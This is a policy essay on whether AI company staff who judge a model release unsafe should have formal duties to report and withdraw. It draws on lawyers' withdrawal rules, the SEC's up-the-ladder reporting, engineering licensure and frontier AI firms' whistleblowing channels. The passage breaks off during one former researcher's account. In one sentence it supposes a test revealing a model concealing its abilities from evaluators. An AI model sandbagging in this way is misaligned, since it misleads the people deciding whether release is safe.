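# Professional duties to withdraw as a model for AI staff facing unsafe deployments

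## What lawyers, engineers and AI staff can do when work looks dangerous

A duty to withdraw requires a professional to stop working for a client or on a project under certain conditions, such as when a client keeps using the work to commit fraud. American lawyers have such duties, as do licensed engineers, but people who build and release AI models do not. Those who think a release is dangerous decide for themselves whether to resign, protest or keep quiet. Whether a formal duty would make their refusals have more effect depends partly on how the older duties work and who enforces them.

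Suppose a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, tells an employee to review the last test results for a new model and approve its launch. The employee concludes from the results that the model would give real help to someone planning an attack, and thinks releasing it would be unsafe.

### Refusing, withdrawing and signalling

The employee can refuse, which here means declining a particular task or signature while keeping the job. The employee can also withdraw, which means stopping all work on the project and may require resigning or only moving to another team. Signalling is any act that lets people outside the company learn that someone refused or withdrew, even if they don't learn why.

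Refusing, withdrawing and signalling can each happen alone, though they are easy to confuse because the cases outsiders hear about are mostly public resignations, which combine withdrawing with signalling. An employee who declines to approve a launch and then goes back to other work on the same model has only refused. One who approves the launch and transfers to another team a week later, without explanation, has only withdrawn. A colleague who keeps working on the model but tells a journalist that somebody would not approve the launch has signalled without refusing or withdrawing.

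Anyone drafting a rule has to consider each act, such as withdrawing or disclosing, separately, because a profession may require one and restrict another. Lawyers must sometimes withdraw, but their duty of confidentiality to clients limits what they can say when they do. Their partial answer is the "noisy withdrawal", in which the lawyer leaves and either gives notice of leaving or disowns earlier work, without disclosing the client's confidences.

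### Where the lawyers' rules get their force

The American Bar Association (ABA) is the national association of US lawyers, but it does not license or discipline them. Its House of Delegates adopted the Model Rules of Professional Conduct in August 1983. According to the ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*, the rules serve as models for the law that governs the profession. They bind a lawyer only when a state adopts them. The ABA's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* shows New Jersey adopting them first, in 1984, and Maine not until 2009. In March 2018 the list included every state except California. California's Supreme Court approved 69 conduct rules of its own that year, according to the State Bar of California's *The State Bar will implement nearly 70 new Rules of Professional Conduct*.

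States also edit the rules they adopt, most recently the rule on withdrawal. In August 2023 the ABA voted 216 to 102 to amend Rule 1.16, on declining and ending a representation, according to Compliance Week's *ABA resolution latest effort to separate lawyers from clients' crimes*. The amendment wrote into the rule a duty to look into the facts of each engagement, and to stop if the client persists in using the lawyer's services for crime or fraud. A New York bar committee then proposed a version that went further. The state's appellate courts softened that proposal in three places and adopted it effective 1 July 2026, almost three years after the ABA's vote (Gross, 2026, *The Amendments to Rule 1.16*). Other states are still considering the amendment. For example, a standing committee of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) had a report on adoption by the states on its agenda for late July.

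Gross also explains why the bar acted. An international body that fights money laundering had found that American lawyers checked their clients too little, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed to put lawyers directly under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The ABA and the New York bar both objected that this would damage client confidentiality, and the New York bar added that the profession could regulate itself. The profession adopted a stricter duty while this proposal, which it liked much less, was under consideration. AI companies seem unlikely to accept a withdrawal rule for their staff without comparable pressure.

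Once a state has adopted a rule, breaking it is grounds for discipline, which can include losing the right to practise. But according to the commentary to the rules the D.C. Bar publishes, compliance is expected to come mainly from understanding and voluntary effort, then from the opinion of peers and the public, and last from disciplinary proceedings.

Lawyers who represent public companies before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, must also follow a federal regulation, 17 CFR Part 205. After the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, courts and commentators asked "Where were the lawyers?" (Bench + Bar of Minnesota, 2023). Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July 2002. Section 307 gave the SEC 180 days to issue minimum standards of conduct for these lawyers, and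 the regulation took effect in August 2003.

The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) states that its regulation, Part 205, overrides conflicting state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. The regulation's central duty is up-the-ladder reporting. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and, if they do not respond properly, to the board or a committee of its independent directors.

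The SEC had first proposed more than that. Its draft of November 2002 would have permitted or, in some circumstances, required a noisy withdrawal, in which the lawyer withdraws and notifies the SEC. The proposal drew 167 comment letters, many of them about this provision and whether the SEC had the authority to impose it. The SEC left it out of the final rule and asked for more comment, offering an alternative in which the company would have to report that its lawyer had withdrawn. Even after Enron and with a mandate from Congress, the SEC adopted internal reporting but held back on notice to outsiders. This suggests that notice to outsiders would also be the part of a rule for AI staff that met the most resistance.

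### Engineering codes, licences and the industrial exemption

Engineers have codes of ethics from their professional societies and, separately, licences from the states. The best-known code, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), tells engineers to put public safety first. A passage quoted in EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* also forbids them to complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If an employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. But a society has little power over non-members, and NSPE warns that its ethics materials do not replace state law or the rules of licensing boards.

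An engineering licence carries legal force, as *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) explains. State law reserves the practice of engineering for licence holders. A board, whose members the governor typically appoints, writes the detailed rules, reviews applicants and hears complaints. The rules include an enforceable code of conduct that puts public safety first. Boards share the results of disciplinary cases, so an engineer who loses a case in one state may be unable to work in others. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, and by 1950 every state had one. *Squared* (NCEES, 2026), the yearly statistics of the council of state boards, counts 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025. Many engineers hold several, so the 537,991 licences held by residents of the issuing state are a better guide to the number of people.

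Most engineering graduates never get a licence, because the law does not require one for the work they do. Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, reviewed the laws of all fifty states as of January 2023 and found exemptions in every one, from three in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Thirty-eight states exempt engineers in manufacturing, 38 exempt people in defence, space or aerospace, and 15 exempt those in research and development. The provisions that cover a company's in-house engineers are usually called the industrial exemption. Industrial companies began to press for it in 1940, when most states already had licensing laws. Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, repeats the view that industry would not have accepted licensing without it.

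Defenders of the industrial exemption argue that a manufacturer already answers for its products through liability law. They also complain that licensing rules differ too much between states for companies that operate in many of them. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), said it would reconsider its support for the exemption if licensing boards made it easier to use a licence in other states. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* argues that exempt engineers do work that affects public safety without being bound by the same legal and ethical requirements as licensed ones. Massachusetts adopted that view for gas companies after a pipeline explosion in 2018 killed one person and injured 21. Swenty and Swenty call industrial exemptions a significant factor in that disaster, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the 2010 BP oil spill, but their study counts exemptions and does not test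 whether licensed engineers would have prevented any of the three.

AI staff are in much the same position as these exempt engineers. They work in-house on a company's product, the company carries the liability, and the law does not require a licensed person to sign off on a release. An exempt mechanical engineer can still choose to sit the exam and take on the duties of a licence, but AI staff have no such option because nobody offers a licence for AI development.

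The closest precedent for licensing AI staff is the licensing of software engineers, which went badly. Texas began licensing them in 1998, although the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed the idea as premature, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022). A national exam followed in 2013 but was dropped in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. In the year to September 2025, 26 of the nearly 30,000 people who sat professional engineering exams took the one in computer engineering, the closest surviving exam. Low demand is to be expected when people can do the same job without a licence. A licence for AI staff would probably fail in the same way unless the law also required one for some part of the work.

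### What AI staff have instead

The employee in the example works first of all under an employment contract, which sets out the work they must do and, usually, what they must keep secret. In nearly every US state either side can end the job at any time, so the employee is free to leave and the company is largely free to dismiss someone who refuses, except where a specific law protects them. Company policies may offer a way to raise concerns, but the company can change those policies.

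The ACM and the IEEE, an association of electrical and electronics engineers, publish voluntary codes of ethics that cover people who work on AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds them short and theoretical, with little specific advice on how to behave. According to Hadley, someone who violates such a code is likely to suffer at most a damaged reputation or restricted membership. Hadley also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, who gave students and professionals eleven ethical decisions about software and found that reading the ACM code beforehand made no difference to their answers. The decisions were hypothetical and carried no penalty, so the result is a reason to doubt codes that people merely read, but much weaker evidence about duties that someone enforces.

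Mittelstadt has a deeper objection to copying the professions. A doctor must put the patient's interests first, and the law backs this with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for the other person's benefit. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent of the patient, and their main duties are to shareholders. Because large teams build AI systems, it is also hard to trace a harmful one back to one person's decision. The first problem looks less serious if the profession being copied is engineering, whose codes already name the public as the party to protect. The second is harder to answer, because an engineer's seal ties a name to a drawing, whereas hundreds of people may work on an AI model without any single approval deciding its release.

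Some AI staff have professional duties. A lawyer employed by an AI company is still bound by the state's conduct rules, and also by Part 205 if the company is publicly traded and the work concerns its securities filings. But Part 205 covers violations of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and similar wrongs, so a dangerous but legal release would not by itself trigger it.

| | Refuse | Withdraw | Signal |
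|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, under state versions of the Model Rules | Must not assist a client's crime or fraud | Must in some cases, may in others | Confidentiality rules out most disclosure, with limited exceptions |
| Lawyers for public companies, under Part 205 | Adds nothing to state rules | Adds nothing to state rules | Must report inside the company; may tell the SEC in limited cases |
| Licensed engineers, under the NSPE code and board rules that match it | Must not complete or seal substandard plans | Must leave the project if the employer insists | Must notify the proper authorities |
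| AI staff | No professional duty; the company may dismiss them | Free to resign, with no duty to do so | No professional duty; contracts often restrict it |

### When a refusal works as a check

A refusal is an effective safety check if it stops, delays or changes a deployment, or if it gets information to someone who can. Deployment here means putting a model into use, whether by public release, under a contract with a customer or inside the company.

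In the example, the refusal fails the test, however principled it was, if the manager hands the approval to a colleague who gives it the same afternoon. It passes if the manager delays the launch for a week to repeat the worrying tests. It also passes if it leads a director to see the results for the first time, even if the board then decides to go ahead. That part of the test is generous, but a check often works by getting a fact to the person with the power to act on it. A resignation that makes headlines but gives nobody in authority new information passes only if the company changes its plans because of it.

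The test deliberately leaves out conscience. Someone may refuse only to avoid taking part in harm, and the professional rules serve that purpose too. A lawyer who drops a fraudulent client avoids taking part in the fraud even if the client hires another firm the next day. The test also leaves out whether the person who refused was right. A refusal that delays a model for a month passes whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so a rule that gives refusals more force also has to state how sure the employee must be, and of what.

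## Deciding when the duty is triggered

A trigger has two parts: the harm it covers and how sure someone must be of that harm before the duty applies. "Withdraw if the client is committing fraud" names a harm but leaves open whether suspicion is enough. For an employee reviewing a model's test results, the harm might be that the model gives an attacker real help. The rule could require anything from one worrying score to proof that someone had used the model in an attack. A rule that sets either part badly will require people to act in almost every case or almost none.

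### What a lawyer must know before withdrawing

Model Rule 1.16(a), as the ABA amended it in August 2023, mostly covers harms that the law has already defined. A lawyer must withdraw if the work will violate the conduct rules or other law. The lawyer must also withdraw if the client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained the limits on what lawyers may do. A client's suggestion of something illegal does not trigger the duty on its own. A rule for AI staff could work the same way, so that a manager's suggestion to skip a safety test triggers the duty only if the manager insists after an employee objects.

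The amended paragraph does not state how sure the lawyer must be that the client is committing a crime. The usual standard comes from Rule 1.2(d), which forbids helping with conduct the lawyer "knows" is criminal or fraudulent. The Colorado Supreme Court Standing Committee on the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct (2024) explained in a draft letter to two of the court's justices that "knows" means actual knowledge. This high bar could tempt lawyers to avoid learning the facts. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) addresses this by treating wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. A lawyer who knows facts that make a crime or fraud highly probable must inquire further.

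A lawyer who reasonably believes, but does not know, that a client is using the lawyer's work for a crime or fraud may withdraw but does not have to. A lawyer may also withdraw when a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. The ABA rejected a proposal to require withdrawal on reasonable belief. Wernz, a former director of Minnesota's lawyer discipline office, calls the rejection a clear mistake because it lets a lawyer keep working for a client who is very likely committing fraud.

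### The duty to find out

A duty that depends on knowledge gives people a reason to avoid finding things out. The 2023 amendment therefore requires lawyers to "inquire into and assess" the facts of each representation, before accepting it and for as long as it lasts. The ABA chose this wording over the stronger "investigate" in an earlier draft.

Before the vote, supporters said the amendment only spelled out what lawyers already owed. Paul Lion, representing the ABA's Business Law Section, asked why, in that case, several major sections were in uproar and some members of a liability committee expected insurance premiums to rise. Laurel Bellows, a former ABA president, objected that the duty went beyond money laundering, human trafficking and terrorist financing, and asked for specifics that lawyers could apply. The ABA's treasurer replied that if the delegates voted no, the US Treasury would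 look for every way to regulate lawyers itself, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA House amends Model Rule to address anti-money-laundering efforts*.

Wernz objects mainly to the drafting, because the new sentence omits the word "reasonable", which limits most duties in the rules. In one of Wernz's examples, a divorce lawyer receives a valuation of the client's business that seems to come from a reputable firm, but the client has altered it. Whether the lawyer had to call the firm to check is unclear. After 42 years of giving ethics opinions, Wernz could not confidently predict how a court would answer.

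In August 2024, the ABA's ethics committee supplied much of the missing detail in Formal Opinion 513. Hoeflich's *ABA Formal Opinion 513* (2024) explains that the opinion makes the required inquiry proportionate to the risk. A lawyer who actually knows of a planned crime or fraud must decline the work, or withdraw if the client persists. A lawyer who knows facts that make a crime or fraud highly probable must ask more questions or decline. But a lawyer who has made a reasonable inquiry and concludes that the work is unlikely to assist a crime may go ahead even if some doubts remain. The committee wrote that this is not a "zero failure" approach and that nobody should judge the lawyer with hindsight. Lawyers need not monitor clients constantly, but they must look again when they become aware of a change that casts doubt on their first assessment.

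A similar duty would forbid an employee at an AI company to approve a launch without opening the test report. It would have to come with a right of access, since employees can only inquire into results the company lets them see. It would also help settle when they should look again, because a surprising capability found in testing would count as a change, but a growing sense of unease would not.

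By March 2026 six states (Wyoming, Arizona, Oregon, North Dakota, Maryland and Massachusetts) had adopted versions of the amendment, according to the D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Proposing Changes to the Comments to D.C. Rule of Professional Conduct 1.16* (2026). The committee recommended leaving the District's rule unchanged and adding guidance only to the comments, because it thinks lawyers there already have the duty. The Washington State Bar Association has proposed adopting the amendment.

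New York's version requires less certainty. Lawyers there must withdraw if they know "or reasonably should know" that the client is using their services for a crime or fraud. The state's courts softened the bar's proposal with three changes that, as Gross describes them, mostly protect lawyers who try to comply. Lawyers need only make reasonable efforts to inquire, and the inquiry can reflect their resources and how well they know the client. A lawyer who reasonably but wrongly thought the inquiry was sufficient has not broken the rule. This combination seems sensible for AI staff too. A lower threshold brings more cases under the duty, and protection for honest mistakes makes it fair to punish people who ignore it.

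### The SEC's double negative

Part 205's duty to report up the ladder is milder than a duty to withdraw, since a mistaken internal report usually does less damage than a mistaken withdrawal. The SEC still had to define how strong the evidence of a material violation must be to trigger it. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented on the draft wanted the duty to apply only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation, but the SEC rejected this as too high a bar.

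The SEC's final definition of "evidence of a material violation" requires credible evidence, which excludes gossip and hearsay. The evidence must make it "unreasonable, under the circumstances, for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely to have happened, to be happening or to be about to happen. "Reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility, but the odds can be less than even.

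The double negative makes this standard stricter than it looks. Suppose ten competent lawyers read the same memo. Six conclude that a violation is reasonably likely, and four conclude that it is not. If both conclusions are reasonable, none of the ten has to report. The duty begins only when a competent lawyer could not reasonably deny that a violation is reasonably likely. So the duty can cover a violation that is fairly improbable, but only if the evidence that it is at least that probable is almost beyond dispute.

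The relevant circumstances include the lawyer's experience, the time available, familiarity with the client and whether there are colleagues to consult. In an AI company, a new employee with an afternoon to read a report would therefore owe less than the head of testing.

Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), three law professors, had criticised the SEC's earlier draft, which set the trigger at information that would lead a lawyer "reasonably to believe" there was a violation. They argued that the law normally uses reasonable belief to discourage people from acting. For a killing to count as self-defence, for example, the person must actually have believed that their life was in danger, and the belief must have been reasonable. The law imposes both requirements because it wants fewer killings. Congress wanted more reports from lawyers, who had been reluctant to make them. Imposing the same two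 requirements would defeat that purpose, because a lawyer who never quite formed the belief would never have to report.

The professors also thought that the draft confused evidence of a violation with the violation itself. A capable lawyer can often find one more fact or possible defence that makes an apparent fraud look innocent. If the duty applies only after the lawyer has ruled out every such possibility, it may never apply. The professors pointed to the behaviour of lawyers in the savings and loan scandal and other financial collapses. Those cases show that lawyers ignored warning signs, but not how many more would have reported if the duty had been worded differently.

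They proposed instead that each step require stronger evidence. Probable cause would be enough for an internal report, while a noisy withdrawal would require evidence that a violation was more likely than not. Richard Painter, another commenter, similarly suggested a report to the chief legal officer if a violation is possible, a report to the board if it is likely, and a noisy withdrawal if it is highly likely. The SEC's draft also set a higher threshold of harm for the last step, requiring that the violation be likely to cause substantial financial injury.

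Koniak and colleagues kept the "reasonably believes" standard for one decision, whether to go straight to the board on the grounds that a report to the chief legal officer or chief executive would be futile. They thought lawyers might be too eager to do that. The standard should therefore depend on which mistake the drafter fears more. Staff at an AI company close to a launch have strong reasons to keep quiet, so an internal report should require little certainty. Withdrawal has more serious consequences for the company and the employee, so it should require more certainty.

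### Four possible triggers for AI staff

A breach of law is the easiest trigger to defend, because a legislature chose the standard and a court can settle disputes about it. But it leaves out dangerous releases that are legal, which are the ones that most worry AI staff. It also requires engineers to recognise a legal violation, which most of them, unlike lawyers, have not learned to do.

A broader trigger is a breach of the company's own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish documents describing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to apply. An employee who relies on the framework is holding the company to its own promise, and can often check the facts against a record of the tests it ran. But the company writes the framework, so it can word a commitment loosely, leave out a risk or amend the text just before a launch. A duty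 based on frameworks would also reward vagueness, since the company with the most precise promises would face the most withdrawals. A drafter could limit the effect of late amendments by applying the version in force when testing began. California's SB 53 also helps by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

A third possibility is a numerical threshold, such as a one in 10,000 chance that the release will kill at least 1,000 people. This would hold every team to the same standard and set the limit on risk in advance. But nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply it. A laboratory test can show that a model gives correct answers about making a pathogen. Estimating deaths from that result requires guessing how many people would try, how many would have failed without the model, and what else would stop them. Two careful analysts could differ by a factor of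 a hundred and so disagree about whether the duty applies. The company would also control most of the data behind the estimate.

A duty triggered by an employee's reasonable belief that a release is unsafe would cover dangers that neither legislators nor the company foresaw, and the company could not avoid it through careful drafting. But cautious employees could avoid forming the belief, as Koniak and colleagues feared, and employees who are already convinced that AI is dangerous could apply the duty to almost any release. The SEC could refer to a "prudent and competent attorney" because lawyers share a training and a body of past decisions. AI staff have much less of either, and competent people among them disagree about basic risks. Engineers' codes do rely on personal judgement when life or property is in danger, but an engineer can usually compare a design with a published technical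 standard.

### A skipped test, a military contract and a fear of extinction

Three cases show how these triggers differ. In the first, a team skips testing whether a model can help with biological weapons because the launch date is now earlier. In the second, the company signs a lawful contract to supply a model to the military, similar to those Google employees have protested. In the third, an employee fears that increasingly capable AI will cause human extinction, but has no particular concern about the model awaiting release.

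| | Breach of law | Breach of framework | Numerical threshold | Reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped safety test | Only where a law requires the test or binds the company to its framework | Yes, if the framework promises the test | Probably not, because there is no result to base a number on | Depends on whether the belief must concern the missing test or the danger |
| Lawful military contract | No | Only if it conflicts with a published commitment | Depends on whether deaths from lawful force count | Staff will disagree |
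| General fear of extinction | No | No, unless this model crosses a stated limit | Depends on the formula; an expected-deaths limit would catch almost every release | Yes for those who share the fear, at every release |

The numerical threshold works worst for the skipped test, because the missing results might have put the model over the limit. A company could therefore escape the duty by testing less. The reasonable belief standard gives an uncertain answer, because the employee may be sure that the test was skipped but have no idea whether the model is dangerous. If the rule requires a belief about danger, that employee can honestly stay silent.

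The framework works best when a test is missing, because people can check whether the test took place without agreeing on a theory of AI risk. Staff should at least report the missing test internally. The omission may be harmless, for instance if a nearly identical model passed the same test a month earlier, so they should withdraw only after managers have heard the objection and insisted on going ahead.

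The military contract is assumed to be lawful, and the framework probably does not mention it. A threshold based on deaths works poorly here because military equipment is often used to kill people. A rule that counts those deaths could prohibit most defence work, while one that excludes lawful uses of force would leave out most of what the protesting staff object to. A test of reasonable belief works no better, because two employees can agree on every fact about the contract and still disagree about whether to help, and more evidence would not settle their disagreement.

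Lawyers are allowed, but not required, to withdraw over such disagreements. The Model Rules let a lawyer leave over action the lawyer finds repugnant, even if other lawyers would not. New York has narrowed this slightly and now requires that a "fundamental disagreement" with the client be one that a reasonable lawyer could have. Permission to withdraw would also suit the military contract, because employees who object could move to other work while colleagues who support the contract stayed on it.

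Whether the risk of extinction triggers the duty depends heavily on how the limit is defined. Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the number of possible deaths by their probability. A one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would reach it, and so would a one in eight million chance of killing all eight billion people. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction at all seriously would put it higher than that, so the duty would apply to almost every release of a frontier model. A limit on the probability alone, say 1 per cent, would avoid this, but staff would disagree about whether a release exceeded the limit, and tests on the model would rarely resolve the disagreement.

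This fear, even if reasonable, is a poor trigger for the duty because it applies equally to last year's model, this year's and the next. An employee with a duty to act on it would have to stop all work on frontier models and, in effect, leave the industry. Under the SEC's formula, the same fear would not trigger the duty at all, because competent people reasonably disagree about it. Formal Opinion 513's requirement to look again after a relevant change is a better filter. If a test showed that a new model was concealing its abilities from its evaluators, the employee would have a specific reason to object to that model.

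These cases favour a two-tier rule. A breach of law or of the framework can support a duty to report when there is credible evidence of the breach, and to withdraw if managers persist. An employee's reasonable belief that a deployment is unsafe can support a permission to step aside. Numerical limits are still useful inside the framework, where a company can commit in advance to a maximum score on a particular test, because a test score is much easier to establish than a forecast of deaths.

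### Would staff gain a veto?

The main objection to a broad trigger is that it would give unelected staff a veto over lawful decisions. The military contract is the clearest example. An elected government decides what the armed forces need, and a company's directors decide what to sell. If employees had to withdraw whenever they reasonably believed that a contract was harmful, a few people with rare skills could block it without answering to anyone for the result. The objection is stronger if withdrawal is mandatory, because the duty would also bind any replacement who learned the same facts and reached the same belief.

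Lawyers' mandatory duties to withdraw mostly depend on standards set by other people. Legislatures define crimes and courts adopt the conduct rules, so the lawyer decides only whether the facts meet those standards. A lawyer who thinks a lawful factory closure will ruin a town may be free to drop the client but has no duty to do so, and the client can hire someone else.

A duty based on law or on the company's framework would work in much the same way. An employee who withdraws over the skipped test is applying a decision that legislators or the company's leaders made earlier, and the company can remove the obstacle by running the test. This answers the objection well, though less completely for frameworks than for laws, because the people who wrote the framework are also the people the duty should restrain. They could delete the promise to run the test, but they would have to do it openly,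 which is harder than quietly skipping a test, and outsiders could ask why.

The same answer does not work for a mandatory duty based on the employee's own belief, or on a probability of disaster that the employee has to estimate, because the employee would then be setting the standard as well as judging the facts. But without these triggers, the duty does not apply to a danger that no law or framework covers. An employee who finds such a danger in the test results may step aside, but a colleague who sees the same results and is willing to approve the launch remains free to do so.

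## Raising the concern inside the company

An employee who objects to a launch will usually tell a manager before refusing or leaving. An internal report doesn't breach confidentiality, and it can inform someone who has the power to delay the launch. But the person who receives it often wants the launch to go ahead. Up-the-ladder reporting takes the concern to someone more senior, and the SEC's Part 205 sets out the steps in the most detail.

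### From the lawyer to the board

If a lawyer at a public company finds credible evidence that an executive is hiding losses, Part 205 requires the lawyer to report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then look into it. If the chief legal officer decides that there was no violation, they must tell the lawyer and explain why. Otherwise, they must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately and tell the lawyer about those steps.

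The lawyer must then take the evidence to the board's audit committee, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the company has made an "appropriate response" within a reasonable time. If the company has no audit committee, the lawyer must go to another committee of directors whom the company does not employ or, if there is none, to the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks it futile to approach the two executives may go directly to the directors. If the directors also respond inadequately, the lawyer must explain the objection to everyone who received the report. The duty ends there, although the lawyer may tell the SEC in limited cases.

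A response is appropriate if it leads the lawyer to reasonably believe that there was no violation, or that the company has stopped the violation and dealt with the consequences. The company can also have another lawyer review the evidence, with the directors' consent. It must then either carry out that lawyer's recommendations or obtain advice that it has a "colorable" defence, meaning one that a lawyer could properly make in court, even if weak.

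Some commenters wanted to let the reporting lawyer rely completely on the chief legal officer's word. The SEC refused, because the officer could then deny a violation without checking. A rule for AI staff needs the same safeguard. A manager's assurance that the company is comfortable with the test results should not settle the matter unless the manager also explains who reviewed them and why they are acceptable.

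The SEC's draft rule required lawyers to document their reports and the responses, because the SEC thought people would handle reports more thoughtfully if they had to write down their decisions. It also cited the case of a law firm associate who had resigned over a company's disclosures. A court dismissed the associate from a later lawsuit because a memo written at the time showed that the associate had taken no part in the fraud. Almost all commenters on the requirement opposed it, arguing that managers would be less candid and that the documents would give the company's opponents in court a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence". The SEC gave way, and the final rule lets lawyers decide whether to document anything.

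AI companies would probably raise the same objection, and with more reason, since attorney-client privilege may protect a lawyer's memo but would not normally protect an engineer's. A written record still seems worth the risk, because without one it would be hard to establish later who knew about a failed test.

### Junior lawyers and the compliance committee

A junior lawyer complies with Part 205 by reporting the evidence to the supervising lawyer, who then becomes responsible for taking it further. A supervisor's orders do not excuse staying silent. If the junior lawyer reasonably believes that the supervisor has not complied, the junior lawyer may report the evidence higher up. A lawyer working directly under the chief legal officer on the matter does not count as a subordinate and must follow every step personally. The SEC kept junior lawyers within the rule because they do much of the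 work and are at least as likely as their supervisors to come across the evidence.

This arrangement would suit a testing team at an AI company. The engineer who ran the test would report the result to the team leader, who would have to take it to senior management. The engineer would face less personal risk, but the team leader could fail to pass the report on without the engineer knowing. Part 205 does not expressly require supervisors to tell junior lawyers what happened to their reports, but a rule for AI staff should require team leaders to tell engineers.

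A company can also offer lawyers a shorter route by setting up a "qualified legal compliance committee". The committee needs at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who are not company employees. It must have written procedures for receiving reports confidentially. The committee decides whether to investigate, can hire experts, and recommends a remedy by majority vote. If the company fails in any material respect to carry out the remedy, the committee may notify the SEC. The company must have set up the committee before the report arrives, so it cannot create a sympathetic one to handle a particular case.

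A lawyer who reports to this committee has no further duty and does not have to judge the company's response. The same rule would appeal to an AI engineer who can recognise a worrying result but does not know whether the proposed safeguards are good enough. But the person who knows the evidence best may then stop following the case.

### Telling the board why someone left

Model Rule 1.13 covers lawyers for organisations of every kind. Paragraph (b) applies when a lawyer knows that someone in the organisation is violating a legal obligation to it, or breaking the law in a way that could make the organisation responsible, and that this is likely to cause the organisation substantial injury. The lawyer must then act in the organisation's best interest. This normally means referring the matter to higher authority and, if the circumstances warrant it, to the highest, usually the board.

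Part 205 leaves lawyers less discretion than Rule 1.13(b), which doesn't require a referral if the lawyer reasonably believes it is not in the organisation's best interest. Rule 1.13(b) is also meant to protect the organisation, so it would cover a model that endangered strangers only if the company also broke the law and was likely to suffer for it, for example through lawsuits. Anyone adapting the rule for AI staff would have to add injury to the public as a ground for referral.

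Paragraph (e) is easier to borrow. Lawyers who withdraw in these circumstances, or who reasonably believe the organisation dismissed them for raising the matter, must do what they reasonably think necessary to make sure its highest authority learns of their departure. Part 205 merely permits a dismissed lawyer to tell the board. The SEC added that permission so that a chief legal officer could not block a report by firing the lawyer who made it.

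AI staff who resign in protest often explain themselves to their colleagues. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over military contracts and sent an internal letter urging colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A version of paragraph (e) for AI staff could require the company to deliver such a letter to its directors. This would take very little effort, and the directors could learn why people were leaving without relying on managers' accounts.

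### Internal channels at AI companies

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. It did so after a public row over confidentiality agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. Transformer questioned how much of the policy was public relations. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) distinguished alleged misconduct from concerns about business or policy decisions. The company would investigate alleged misconduct and in some cases take it to the board's audit committee. A lawful but dangerous launch would probably have counted as a business decision.

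OpenAI has since made AI safety concerns a separate category with its own review process. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the category includes breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. AIWI also says that subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, which may go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The update also includes timelines and commitments about communication, which AIWI considers an improvement.

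Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to AIWI, the anonymous channel's policy covers only suspected breaches of that framework. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's conduct. Both are executives, whereas under Part 205 an unresolved report eventually goes to directors whom the company does not employ.

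Google has published less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it pointed to its public code of conduct and mentioned several internal whistleblowing policies. Alibaba's code tells employees to report to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions. More companies may publish their policies now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to put pressure on their competitors.

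Under Part 205, a lawyer who gets a poor response must take the evidence to the directors. At OpenAI, whether a safety concern reaches the directors depends on decisions by people other than the one who raised it. This is the most important difference for someone drafting a withdrawal rule.

### Alex Turner's attempt at Google DeepMind

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), former research scientist Alex Turner describes in unusual detail how he pursued a concern inside the company. He tells only his own side and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. Press reports confirm the contract he opposed, but not how managers handled his proposal.

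In early 2026 Turner objected to Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested that he write to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied.

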